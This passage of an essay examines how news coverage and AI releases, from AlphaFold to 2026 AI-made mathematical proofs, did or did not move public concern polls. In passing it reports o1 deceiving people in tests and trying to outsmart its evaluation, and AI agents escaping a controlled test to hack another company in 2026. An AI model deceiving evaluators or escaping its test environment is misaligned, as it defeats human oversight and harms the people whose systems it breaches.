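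The contest, called CASP, is a blind test. Every two years its organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of about 100 proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Assessors then compare each prediction with the real structure without knowing which team made the prediction. To calculate the main score, they lay the predicted chain over the real one and average the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. A prediction with 75%, 90%, 97% and 100% of its amino acids within those limits would score 90.5.

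AlphaFold scored above 90 for around two thirds of the proteins, according to CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020). Above that score, the differences between predicted and measured structures are about as small as the errors in laboratory work. On proteins of moderate difficulty, AlphaFold scored around 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. It did less well on groups of proteins that distort one another's shapes. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had been trying for a decade to solve the structure of a bacterial protein, and AlphaFold's prediction gave his laboratory the answer in half an hour.

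AlphaFold was arguably a bigger achievement than winning at Go. DeepMind opened a free database of its predicted protein structures in July 2021 and expanded it a year later to about 200 million, covering nearly every protein known to science. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) searched 5 million publications for signs of AlphaFold's influence, having chosen it as a case study partly because researchers had not expected it to perform so well. According to Google DeepMind's (2025) account of that analysis, scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures.

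### A triumph with named beneficiaries

CASP's press release went out in the first winter of the pandemic and mentioned cancer, dementia and COVID-19 in its first paragraph, so reporters had ready examples of who might benefit. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, collected the headlines that week for *Protein folding and science communication* (Nerlich, 2020). *The Times*, the *Daily Star* and the *i* all wrote of biology's "holy grail", and the *Daily Mail* had "Riddle that could cure the incurable". Other papers announced a revolution, a game changer or a giant leap.

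Some scientists and science writers objected that the news was exaggerated, but their criticism would not give newspaper readers a reason to be afraid. Philip Ball warned that much of the excitement relied on an obsolete idea of life as a code to crack. The computational biologist Lior Pachter accepted Google's publicity but objected to colleagues "screaming" that protein folding was solved. When DeepMind expanded the database in 2022, Asimov Press, which publishes writing about biology, graded news outlets on their coverage and criticized its accuracy. An essay for 4S, a society for the social study of science, attacked AlphaFold as a "solutionist, openwashed, gamified" way of doing research.

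Biosecurity specialists did see a risk that software that predicts and helps design proteins might also help somebody design a harmful one, and researchers have discussed how to prevent that. The discussion stayed largely within their field. It does not appear in Nerlich's collection of headlines, though her search was quick and she did not sample systematically.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analysed articles that eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland published between 14 November 2020 and 17 November 2022. This period runs from two weeks before AlphaFold's result to two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Trained coders read 1,588 articles and assigned each interpretation of AI they found to one of six frames. Progress was the most common frame, at 35.5%, followed by scientific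 and technical uncertainty at 16% and economic consequences at 13.1%, while ethics and morality was the least common.

The progress frame can be negative as well as positive, because it also covers misuse and threats to privacy. The human coders found that its uses were mostly positive. An automated analysis of the same newspapers found more negative ones, which Zai and colleagues attribute mainly to the software's poor grasp of context. They did not report AlphaFold stories separately, but they give protein structures as an example of a subject on which scientists might announce a breakthrough, and they note that other statements in the press toned such claims down.

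This coverage fits the news-framing explanation, since a technology that reporters presented as a benefit to medicine did not alarm the public. But most of the public had not heard of the technology. In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults about nine uses of AI. *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* reports the opinions of people who had heard of each use, and *What Americans Want From AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the awareness figures.

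| Use of AI | Had heard at least a little | Of those, called it a major advance | Of those, called it a minor advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots that perform parts of surgery | 59% | 56% | 22% |
| Predicting extreme weather | 46% | 50% | 35% |
| Making images from typed keywords | 44% | 31% | 39% |
| Predicting protein structures | Under 25% | 59% | 27% |

People who knew about protein prediction admired it more than any other use in this table. But so few knew about it that at most about 15% of all adults had both heard of it and thought it a major advance. Two years after the "holy grail" headlines, more than three quarters of Americans did not recognise it. If Americans had read alarming reports about AlphaFold and forgotten them just as thoroughly, general concern would probably still have stayed flat.

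### Two Nobel prizes in two days

The Nobel prizes of October 2024 allow a closer comparison of how reporters presented AI, because the same academy honoured work on neural networks twice in two days. On 8 October it gave the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early research that made modern machine learning possible. The next day it gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold, and the other half to David Baker, who designs new proteins.

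*Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, mentioned "new threats for humanity" in its first sentence. Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, told reporters AI would be wonderful in many respects but that people had to worry about it "getting out of control". Hopfield compared machine learning to work on viruses and nuclear energy. Ellen Moons, of the Nobel committee, also said machine learning's rapid development had raised concerns about the future.

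The Associated Press report the next day, *Nobel Prize in chemistry honors 3 scientists who used AI* (2024), was about medicines, vaccines and enzymes that might break down plastic. Baker described a possible nasal spray against viruses such as the one that causes COVID-19. The only passage about danger quoted Hinton, who had won the physics prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentioned no risks in its official announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024). It said more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, including for research on antibiotic resistance.

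*Fortune* drew a similar contrast between the two prizes. The headline on Confino's (2024) article called Hinton a "front man of alarm", while Fortune's (2024) report on the chemistry prize quoted Jumper's belief that work with AI would make people healthy. *The Independent* was an exception. Its article on Hinton (Coates, 2024) had a headline about AI's growing danger, but its report on Hassabis, *AI in wrong hands could be 'used for harm'* (Marshall, 2024), also led with a warning. It quotes Hassabis as saying that "bad actors" could misuse AI and that research on the risks had to start "in a really big way". But Hassabis was talking about AI in general and thought that the systems of the time were not dangerous, so the report gave readers little reason to worry about protein prediction.

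The difference between the two stories came partly from the technologies. The physics prize honoured the foundations of almost all modern AI, including chatbots, while AlphaFold does one job. But the laureates also chose what to talk about. In a telephone interview for the Nobel Prize website (2024), Hinton brought up the "existential threat" of AI taking over and asked governments to make companies spend more on safety research. He hoped the prize would make him more credible when he said that language models really understand what they are saying. The chemistry winners, announced the next day, mostly talked about curing disease. This contrast is consistent with Birkland's account of focusing events, in which somebody has to make the case that an event reveals a problem.

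Hinton's warnings made headlines but had no visible effect on public opinion. YouGov's next poll on extinction, which began seven weeks later, showed no rise in concern, and support for AI in Jones's daily surveys did not start to fall until the following spring. Concern could have risen briefly and faded within those seven weeks, but the polls are still evidence against the idea that people worry whenever the news gives them a reason to. GZERO Media's *What two Nobel Prizes mean for AI* describes the prizes as celebrations of what AI can do at its best, and perhaps most people saw them that way despite Hinton's warnings.

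### How a sentence becomes a picture

The image generators reached the public in the months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. OpenAI admitted people gradually from a waiting list, which it dropped in September. Midjourney opened to everyone in July. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a home computer with a good graphics card. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) counts from the first trial versions and so gives a different order, with Midjourney first, in March, and DALL-E 2 following in July.

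DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both use a method known as diffusion, and Midjourney, which has published little about its system, probably does too. During training, developers take a picture with a caption and mix it with random noise, like the static on an old television:

noisy picture = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The picture is almost clean when *a* is close to 1, and only static remains when *a* is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to estimate which part is noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and removes a little of the estimated noise in each of dozens of steps.

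The written description steers each step. The program estimates the noise twice, once with the description (*n*₁) and once without it (*n*₀), then exaggerates the difference by using *n*₀ + *w*(*n*₁ − *n*₀). If *n*₁ is 0.3 and *n*₀ is 0.2 at one point in the picture, and *w* is 7, the program uses 0.9, which pushes the picture much harder towards the description than 0.3 would. A higher *w* makes the pictures match the description more closely but vary less.

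An image generator can make new pictures only because its developers trained it on an enormous number of existing ones, mostly copied from the web. It does not paste together stored pictures, as some critics believed, although researchers have since got Stable Diffusion to reproduce a few of its training images almost exactly. Much of the anger about these tools was about where the training images came from.

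### Art prizes, protests and lawsuits

In late August 2022 Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop game company, won first prize for digital art by emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in Midjourney. He had put the program's name on the entry. The judges later said they had not realised it was an AI tool but would have given him the prize anyway. "A.I. won. Humans lost," Allen told the *New York Times*. Headlines had also presented Deep Blue's victory as a contest between humans and AI, but Deep Blue had beaten a famous world champion, while Allen was competing against amateurs and beginners for a $300 prize.

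Professional artists had more to lose, because people were typing the names of living illustrators into the generators and getting passable imitations of their style. In December 2022, artists protested on ArtStation, a website where many of them show their work to employers, by filling its front pages with copies of a crossed-out "AI" sign. They wanted the site to keep AI-generated pictures separate from theirs, and they objected that companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment.

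The first big lawsuits followed in January 2023. Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in California. The judge dismissed most of their claims that October, but in August 2024 he let their main copyright claims go ahead. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London. It had to drop its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an illegal copy, and found only that some early images had infringed Getty's trademarks by reproducing its watermark. The judgment left open whether training on other people's pictures without permission is lawful in Britain. By then Disney and Universal had also sued Midjourney over pictures of their film characters. The US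 Copyright Office refused in 2023 to register Allen's picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated.

Artists asked for consent, credit and payment, and much of the public seems to have sympathised. In a later Pew survey, which Brian Kennedy summarised for the Benton Institute, 54% of Americans thought that programs such as ChatGPT and DALL-E needed to credit the sources they rely on, and only 14% thought they did not. But copyright disputes do not threaten most people personally. The obvious culprit is a company, and courts have long experience settling such cases. Someone could fully support the illustrators and still tell Pew that they were equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life.

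Faked images threaten far more people, since anyone can be deceived by one or appear in one. But the best-known examples came after Pew's December 2022 poll. In March 2023, many people mistook a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket for a photograph, and fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested spread widely. Two months later, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The flat 2022 result therefore cannot show how people respond to convincing fakes, which may have contributed to the rise in concern in 2023. If so, the effect did not grow with the problem. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views in January 2024, yet Pew's figure for concern that August was no higher than a year earlier.

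### What Twitter users thought, by occupation

Miyazaki and colleagues show how much the artists' reaction differed from other people's. They collected English-language Twitter posts from January 2019 to 26 March 2023 that named ChatGPT, the main image generators or several other tools. After removing irrelevant posts and accounts that looked automated, they had about 3.1 million posts by 1.1 million people. They identified occupations by searching profiles for words such as "lawyer" or "illustrator", and kept the 30 most common occupations.

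A language model then estimated how likely each post was to be positive, neutral or negative. Each post's score is the positive probability minus the negative one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A post rated 60% likely to be positive and 10% likely to be negative scores 0.5. The researchers averaged the scores for each person before averaging across people, so that frequent posters would not dominate. Because some occupations are more negative than others on any subject, they also compared each group's score with its tone in a random sample of posts.

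People in most occupations wrote more positively about the new tools than about other topics. Product managers, data scientists and lawyers were among the most positive. Illustrators were by far the most negative, and streamers, artists and writers were also relatively negative. Illustrators and artists wrote mainly about copyright, and one post accused Stable Diffusion of using data "based on art theft". Apart from streamers, hardly anyone mentioned fakes. Overall, people wrote more positively about image generators than about chatbots, even though image generators caused the most organised protest.

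Posts on Twitter are a poor substitute for a poll. People who post about a new tool are often those who enjoy new tools, and Twitter's users are younger on average than the general population. A cheerful tone also doesn't rule out concern, since someone can post a funny picture from Midjourney and still think that AI will do more harm than good. When the researchers checked the language model against 99 posts that people had labelled, it did reasonably well but made plenty of mistakes. Those mistakes matter less for the comparison between occupations if the model made the same kinds for illustrators as for lawyers.

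Miyazaki and colleagues also found that people in occupations whose work overlaps more with AI tended to be more positive about it, which they thought might mean that familiarity reduces fear. The evidence is much stronger for chatbots than for image generators. The correlation between exposure to language AI and a positive tone about chatbots was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. For image generators it was only 0.32, which could easily be chance with so few occupations. The effect of exposure may also depend on the job, since data scientists could see Midjourney as a sign of demand for their skills, while illustrators could see it as a cheaper replacement for them.

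The researchers then compared what people posted about AI in general in the 60 days before and after they first mentioned one of the tools. For users as a whole, the tone did not change, but it became more positive after a first mention of Midjourney and, surprisingly, among illustrators. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that illustrators may have admired the pictures at first and become angry once they learned about the training data. The result may also be due to chance, since one or two of the 30 occupations tested would probably show a change by chance alone, and three did. A first post about a tool is not necessarily a first use of it, so this is at best indirect evidence of how trying one affects people.

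### Did enough people try them?

General concern stayed flat even though anyone could use the image generators, which counts against the personal-use explanation. But far fewer people tried them than later tried ChatGPT. When OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September 2022, it reported 1.5 million active users of DALL-E 2. Even if all of them were American adults, they would be about 0.6% of the adult population. When Pew asked that December, more than half of Americans had heard nothing about making images from typed keywords.

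Twitter shows a similar gap in attention. Miyazaki and colleagues kept about 230,000 posts about Stable Diffusion and 1.75 million about ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had been out for only half as long. This is roughly 1,100 posts a day for Stable Diffusion and 15,000 for ChatGPT. The number of people using general AI hashtags stayed much the same through the summer and autumn of 2022, despite the new image generators, and rose quickly only from December. Google searches followed the same pattern.

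Pew's flat reading is weak evidence about how using an image generator affects concern. Suppose, generously, that 5% of American adults had tried one by December 2022, and that trying it made a quarter of those who were not already "more concerned than excited" switch to that answer. About 62% of people were not in that group, so concern would have risen by 0.05 × 0.62 × 0.25, or less than 1 percentage point, which is too small a change for Pew's surveys to detect reliably.

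The same arithmetic counts against using this reply to defend the personal-use explanation. By the summer of 2023, when Pew Research Center found that concern had jumped by 14 points, only 18% of Americans had used ChatGPT. Even if every user who was not already "more concerned than excited" had switched, the national figure would have risen by only about 11 points, assuming users started out as concerned as everyone else. In early 2025, Pew found that 66% of adults had still never used ChatGPT. Most of the people whose answers changed in 2023 must have been reacting to something they had read, watched or heard from others.

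## Reasoning models and machine-made mathematics

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI gave paying subscribers an early version of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It was far better than earlier chatbots at mathematics, programming and science, but about the same at many of the things people used ChatGPT for.

### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The company published few details, but the Chinese firm DeepSeek later explained how it had trained a similar model, R1. The model attempts the same problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a simple program checks the final answers. In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each attempt then affects the model in proportion to

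(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts, without needing to be shown a solution.

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to detect its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. Its accuracy rose with more computing time, both in training and in reasoning before each answer. OpenAI plotted this time on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing time.

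On AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the best American high school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, since failed attempts tend to produce different wrong answers. Using a program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics olympiad qualifier) | 12% | 74% |
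| MATH (competition problems) | 60% | 95% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Better than 11% of competitors | Better than 89% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 77% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 88% | 91% |

OpenAI also gave the science questions to people with doctorates in the relevant fields, and o1 was the first model to beat them. The gain in general knowledge was much smaller, because GPT-4o had left little room for improvement. In another test, people compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o and the early version of o1. They strongly preferred o1's answers in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer them for some writing tasks.

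### The risk report

OpenAI (2024) rated the overall risk of the full version of o1 "medium" in the safety report it published with the model that December. This was the highest level at which the company's rules allowed a release. OpenAI rated the risk medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and for acting independently. It found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not give a beginner the laboratory skills to make one. Outside testers also found that o1 sometimes deceived people in situations designed to encourage deception.

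A reporter could have written an alarming story from this, and the technology and business press covered the ratings, which OpenAI had first published in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* mentioned that one model had tried to outsmart its evaluation. Sherwood News, a business site, called the risk categories "potentially terrifying" and greeted the low ratings with "Phew." But the same safety report described o1 as OpenAI's most robust model so far at resisting misuse, and a middling grade on a company's own scale is not very newsworthy.

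There seems to be no count of how many general news outlets mentioned the rating. The best evidence of their interest in reasoning models is their coverage of o1's successor, o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. In his *Time* essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that many mainstream news sites had still not mentioned o3 weeks later, while headlines in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* suggested that AI was slowing down. Lovely did not count articles systematically, and most newsrooms are short-staffed just before Christmas. Still, readers of those papers could easily have ended the year believing that progress had stalled.

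### Releases and readings

The table sets the main releases beside the polls on general concern and extinction concern.

| Date | Release | Poll reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–18 August 2024 | | General concern 51% (Pew) |
| 12 September 2024 | Early version of o1, for subscribers | |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | | Extinction concern 36% (YouGov) |
| 5 December 2024 | Full version of o1, for subscribers | |
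| 20 December 2024 | o3 announced | |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, free to anyone | |
| 5–7 March 2025 | | Extinction concern 37% (YouGov) |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, for subscribers | |
| 9–15 June 2025 | | General concern 50% (Pew) |
| 27–30 June 2025 | | Extinction concern 43% (YouGov) |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, free to anyone | |
| 22–28 June 2026 | | General concern 52% (Pew) |

At the end of November 2024, eleven weeks after o1 first appeared, YouGov found extinction concern at 36%, its lowest recorded level. This does not mean o1 reduced concern, which had been falling since April 2023. If concern had kept falling at the pace of that first year, it would have been slightly lower, at about 34%. Few people had used o1, and the full version came out two days after the poll closed.

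Blaming o3 for the rise that followed would be equally hasty. Support for AI in Jones's daily surveys began to fall around 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release, but he can date the change only to within about a month. Early that April, the United States also announced steep new tariffs and share prices fell sharply, so Americans had other reasons to feel gloomy.

### DeepSeek and the wrong kind of alarm

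DeepSeek R1 did cause alarm, though mostly among investors and politicians. It performed about as well as o1 on mathematics, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. The company had also reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the final training run of R1's base model, excluding earlier research. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected.

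Journalists covered R1 mainly as a financial shock and a development in the rivalry between the United States and China. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry. Journalists also asked whether limits on advanced chip sales to China had failed, and warned that the DeepSeek app sent users' data to China and avoided subjects the Chinese government censors.

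R1's price and nationality caused the alarm, since o1 had similar abilities and had been available for four months without upsetting the markets. In YouGov's next poll on extinction, five weeks after Nvidia's shares fell, concern was practically unchanged at 37%. Heavy, worried coverage of AI evidently does not make people fear for humanity if the coverage is about something else. Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, which also seems to have alarmed Washington more than the public.

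### Proofs that nobody can read

By 2026, reasoning models were settling questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are drawn on a flat sheet. Erdős knew that points arranged in a grid give slightly more than *n* such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better as *n* grows, but the model found arrangements that do.

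*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI went on to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, and in October it released more than 700 results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

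The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every number at which it equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. This matters because the zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their expected frequency. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates that by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that size can be no more than about 1.1 million, and similarly tight limits hold for all larger numbers.

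Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and confirmed it. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. Alpöge had also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

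People watching AlphaGo could at least see Lee Sedol lose. The public had to take mathematicians' word that the Riemann hypothesis was a hard problem, and the mathematicians themselves had to rely on a computer for assurance that the proof was correct.

### How the news told it

News coverage of these results was mostly about mathematics. In July, Claude helped Alpöge disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and Fortune (2026) quoted the mathematician Akhil Mathew's complaint that the result could be checked but did not "tell a story". The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) stressed that humans could not read the Riemann proof. Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), in *The Week*, referred to "difficult questions", but its title limits them to mathematics.

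Some coverage hinted at danger. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. In the *New Indian Express*, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (Kanjilal, 2026) suggested that the proof might change cryptography, which protects bank accounts and private messages. People could easily understand such a threat, but it is a weak one, because cryptographers had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and confirming it does not by itself give anyone a faster way to break a code.

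In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compared the result to Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous surprise in its match against Lee Sedol. Yates thought people would remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. But it was hard to present the proof as a defeat for humanity, because no human had lost to the AI as Lee Sedol had lost to AlphaGo. The central figure was a human mathematician who had used an AI system, and another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was already circulating a 900-page draft proof written without AI.

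### Who was worried

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* found many mathematicians fairly hopeful about their own future. One expected AI to take over the technical details while people kept supplying new theories, much as they had found new problems after computers took over calculation.

As with the illustrators of 2022, the people who could best judge the machine's work were also those it might replace.

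People who already feared AI were worried for everyone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything a computer can test, which includes making better AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, not yet fit for a weapon but made by a process that might soon produce weapons-grade material. He also argued that, unlike earlier successes, this one couldn't be explained away by asking whether AI had merely solved the famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had named this problem in advance.

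The proof surprised forecasters. Williams reports that a group with strong records had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year. Williams could still offer a deflating explanation, which was that skill at mathematics may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that such explanations would always be available. This one may be correct, but the proof alone isn't enough to tell.

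No known poll shows whether the Riemann proof worried the public. The day after the announcement, YouGov asked Americans in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) whether AI would solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. Someone could answer yes to that question about ability whether they welcomed the prospect or feared it. Two weeks before the proof, YouGov had asked a more useful question in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), and repeating it would give at least a rough comparison.

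The unit distance result came about a month before Pew's June 2026 survey, which found general concern two points higher than a year earlier. Any effect on concern must have been small, and Pew did not ask whether people had heard of the result. Many who had may have been pleased by it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a poll from September 2026, found Americans optimistic about scientific advances in AI but concerned about jobs.

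### Has progress become invisible?

Lovely argues that reasoning models got a quiet reception because most people never see what has improved. Few do graduate-level science or repair large software projects, though the best score on one standard test of software repair had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Most people do see chatbots invent facts or miscount the letters in "strawberry", and these errors make it easy to dismiss the improvements.

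Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025) describes a different obstacle. It divides AI's uses into those where performance is already so good that it is hard to improve, and those, such as biology, where progress continues but will take years to reach consumers. Old and new models both give good answers to someone who asks for a recipe or a polite email. The two accounts disagree about how well chatbots handled everyday questions, but each could be true for different users.

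In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred o1's answers on mathematics but not on some writing tasks. Advances that impressed specialists could also seem unremarkable to the public. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* praised o1 for answering correctly that 9.9 is more than 9.11 and that filling a car with helium will not make it float away. People who had followed language models saw these as real advances, but anyone else would have expected a computer to get such questions right already.

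Most people did not use reasoning models even when they could. Free users of ChatGPT had access to one from early 2025, but fewer than 1% of them used such models on any given day before GPT-5 was released that August, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. GPT-5 switched to slower reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it, and the share rose to 7% within days. Many users were still disappointed because they had expected a larger improvement, and some missed the friendlier tone of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn but soon restored for subscribers.

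The public does believe that AI is advancing quickly, so invisibility cannot be the whole explanation. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought so in a poll published in October, too soon after OpenAI's mass release of results for the release to have affected the answers much. In July, YouGov found that 33% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring complex reasoning, while 28% thought it was worse. In addition, 30% thought it was a better thinker than the average college professor, and 29% thought it was a worse one. People who already believe that a machine can outthink a professor may not be shocked to learn that it has proved a theorem.

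The same poll suggests that using AI makes its abilities more visible, since heavy users were more likely than others to rate its reasoning above that of humans. But YouGov had found in 2025 that frequent users were also more optimistic about AI's effect on society. If more people noticed what the newest models can do, they might be more impressed without being more afraid.

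## When concern did rise, in 2023 and in September 2026

Since Pew began asking in 2021, general concern about AI has jumped only once, between December 2022 and August 2023. The rise in September 2026 was smaller and is harder to establish. It followed a summer of incidents and a series of warnings from inside AI companies, and no consumer product set it off.

### The first half of 2023

Much happened between the two Pew polls, which were less than eight months apart. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio,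 a pioneer of neural networks.

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Pew began its summer interviews two months later.

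The 14-point rise reflects all of these events together, along with whatever else made people uneasy that spring. School districts had banned ChatGPT over cheating, and fake pictures of the Pope and Donald Trump had fooled people online. Hollywood's writers went on strike on 2 May, and their demands included limits on AI.

Monmouth polled in late January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before GPT-4 and the warnings, and its harm-or-good figure matched the one from 2015. This is only a rough guide to how people would have answered Pew's question, which is worded differently, and the harm figure could have fallen and recovered between 2015 and 2023.

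The age pattern also suggests that ChatGPT alone did not cause the rise. Concern rose slightly more among people aged 65 and over, who used ChatGPT least, than among adults under 30, who used it most. If trying the chatbot had caused most of the rise, concern should have risen most among young people.

But the warnings of 2023 probably would not have happened without the releases. The open letter set its limit at GPT-4, and Hinton said he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. A release can raise concern indirectly, by giving well-known scientists a reason to speak. So there is no sensible way to divide the 14 points among ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Hinton. No comparable wave of warnings accompanied o1 or o3, and Pew's figure stayed flat, though by then half the public was already more concerned than excited.

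The warnings about extinction had surprisingly little effect on how many people told YouGov they feared it. YouGov took its first reading on 3 April, after the open letter but before Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement, and its November reading was three points lower. Unless the figure rose in June and fell again by the autumn, two of the most widely reported warnings of extinction did not increase the number of people who feared it. Perhaps most people concluded only that the experts were nervous, which would be enough to change an answer to Pew's broad question about AI in daily life.

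Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers across the United States in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to improve innovation and infrastructure. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Most supported government regulation. Support was stronger and more consistent among Democrats, and a majority of Republicans supported it only in the 2023 survey.

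That survey has the same weakness as Pew's, since everything from ChatGPT's release to the extinction statement fell between its two waves. It does suggest that the 2023 change occurred among both Democrats and Republicans. In Pew's surveys, concern also rose by similar amounts in both parties between 2021 and 2023.

### A summer of incidents and a week of warnings

OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test over the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company's systems before either company knew. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

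Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He added that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under control, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligent system.

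Politicians responded within about two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed the fears.

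### New questions and repeated ones

Pollsters began surveying people within days, but most of the headlines were based on questions with no known earlier results, so they could not show a rise in concern.

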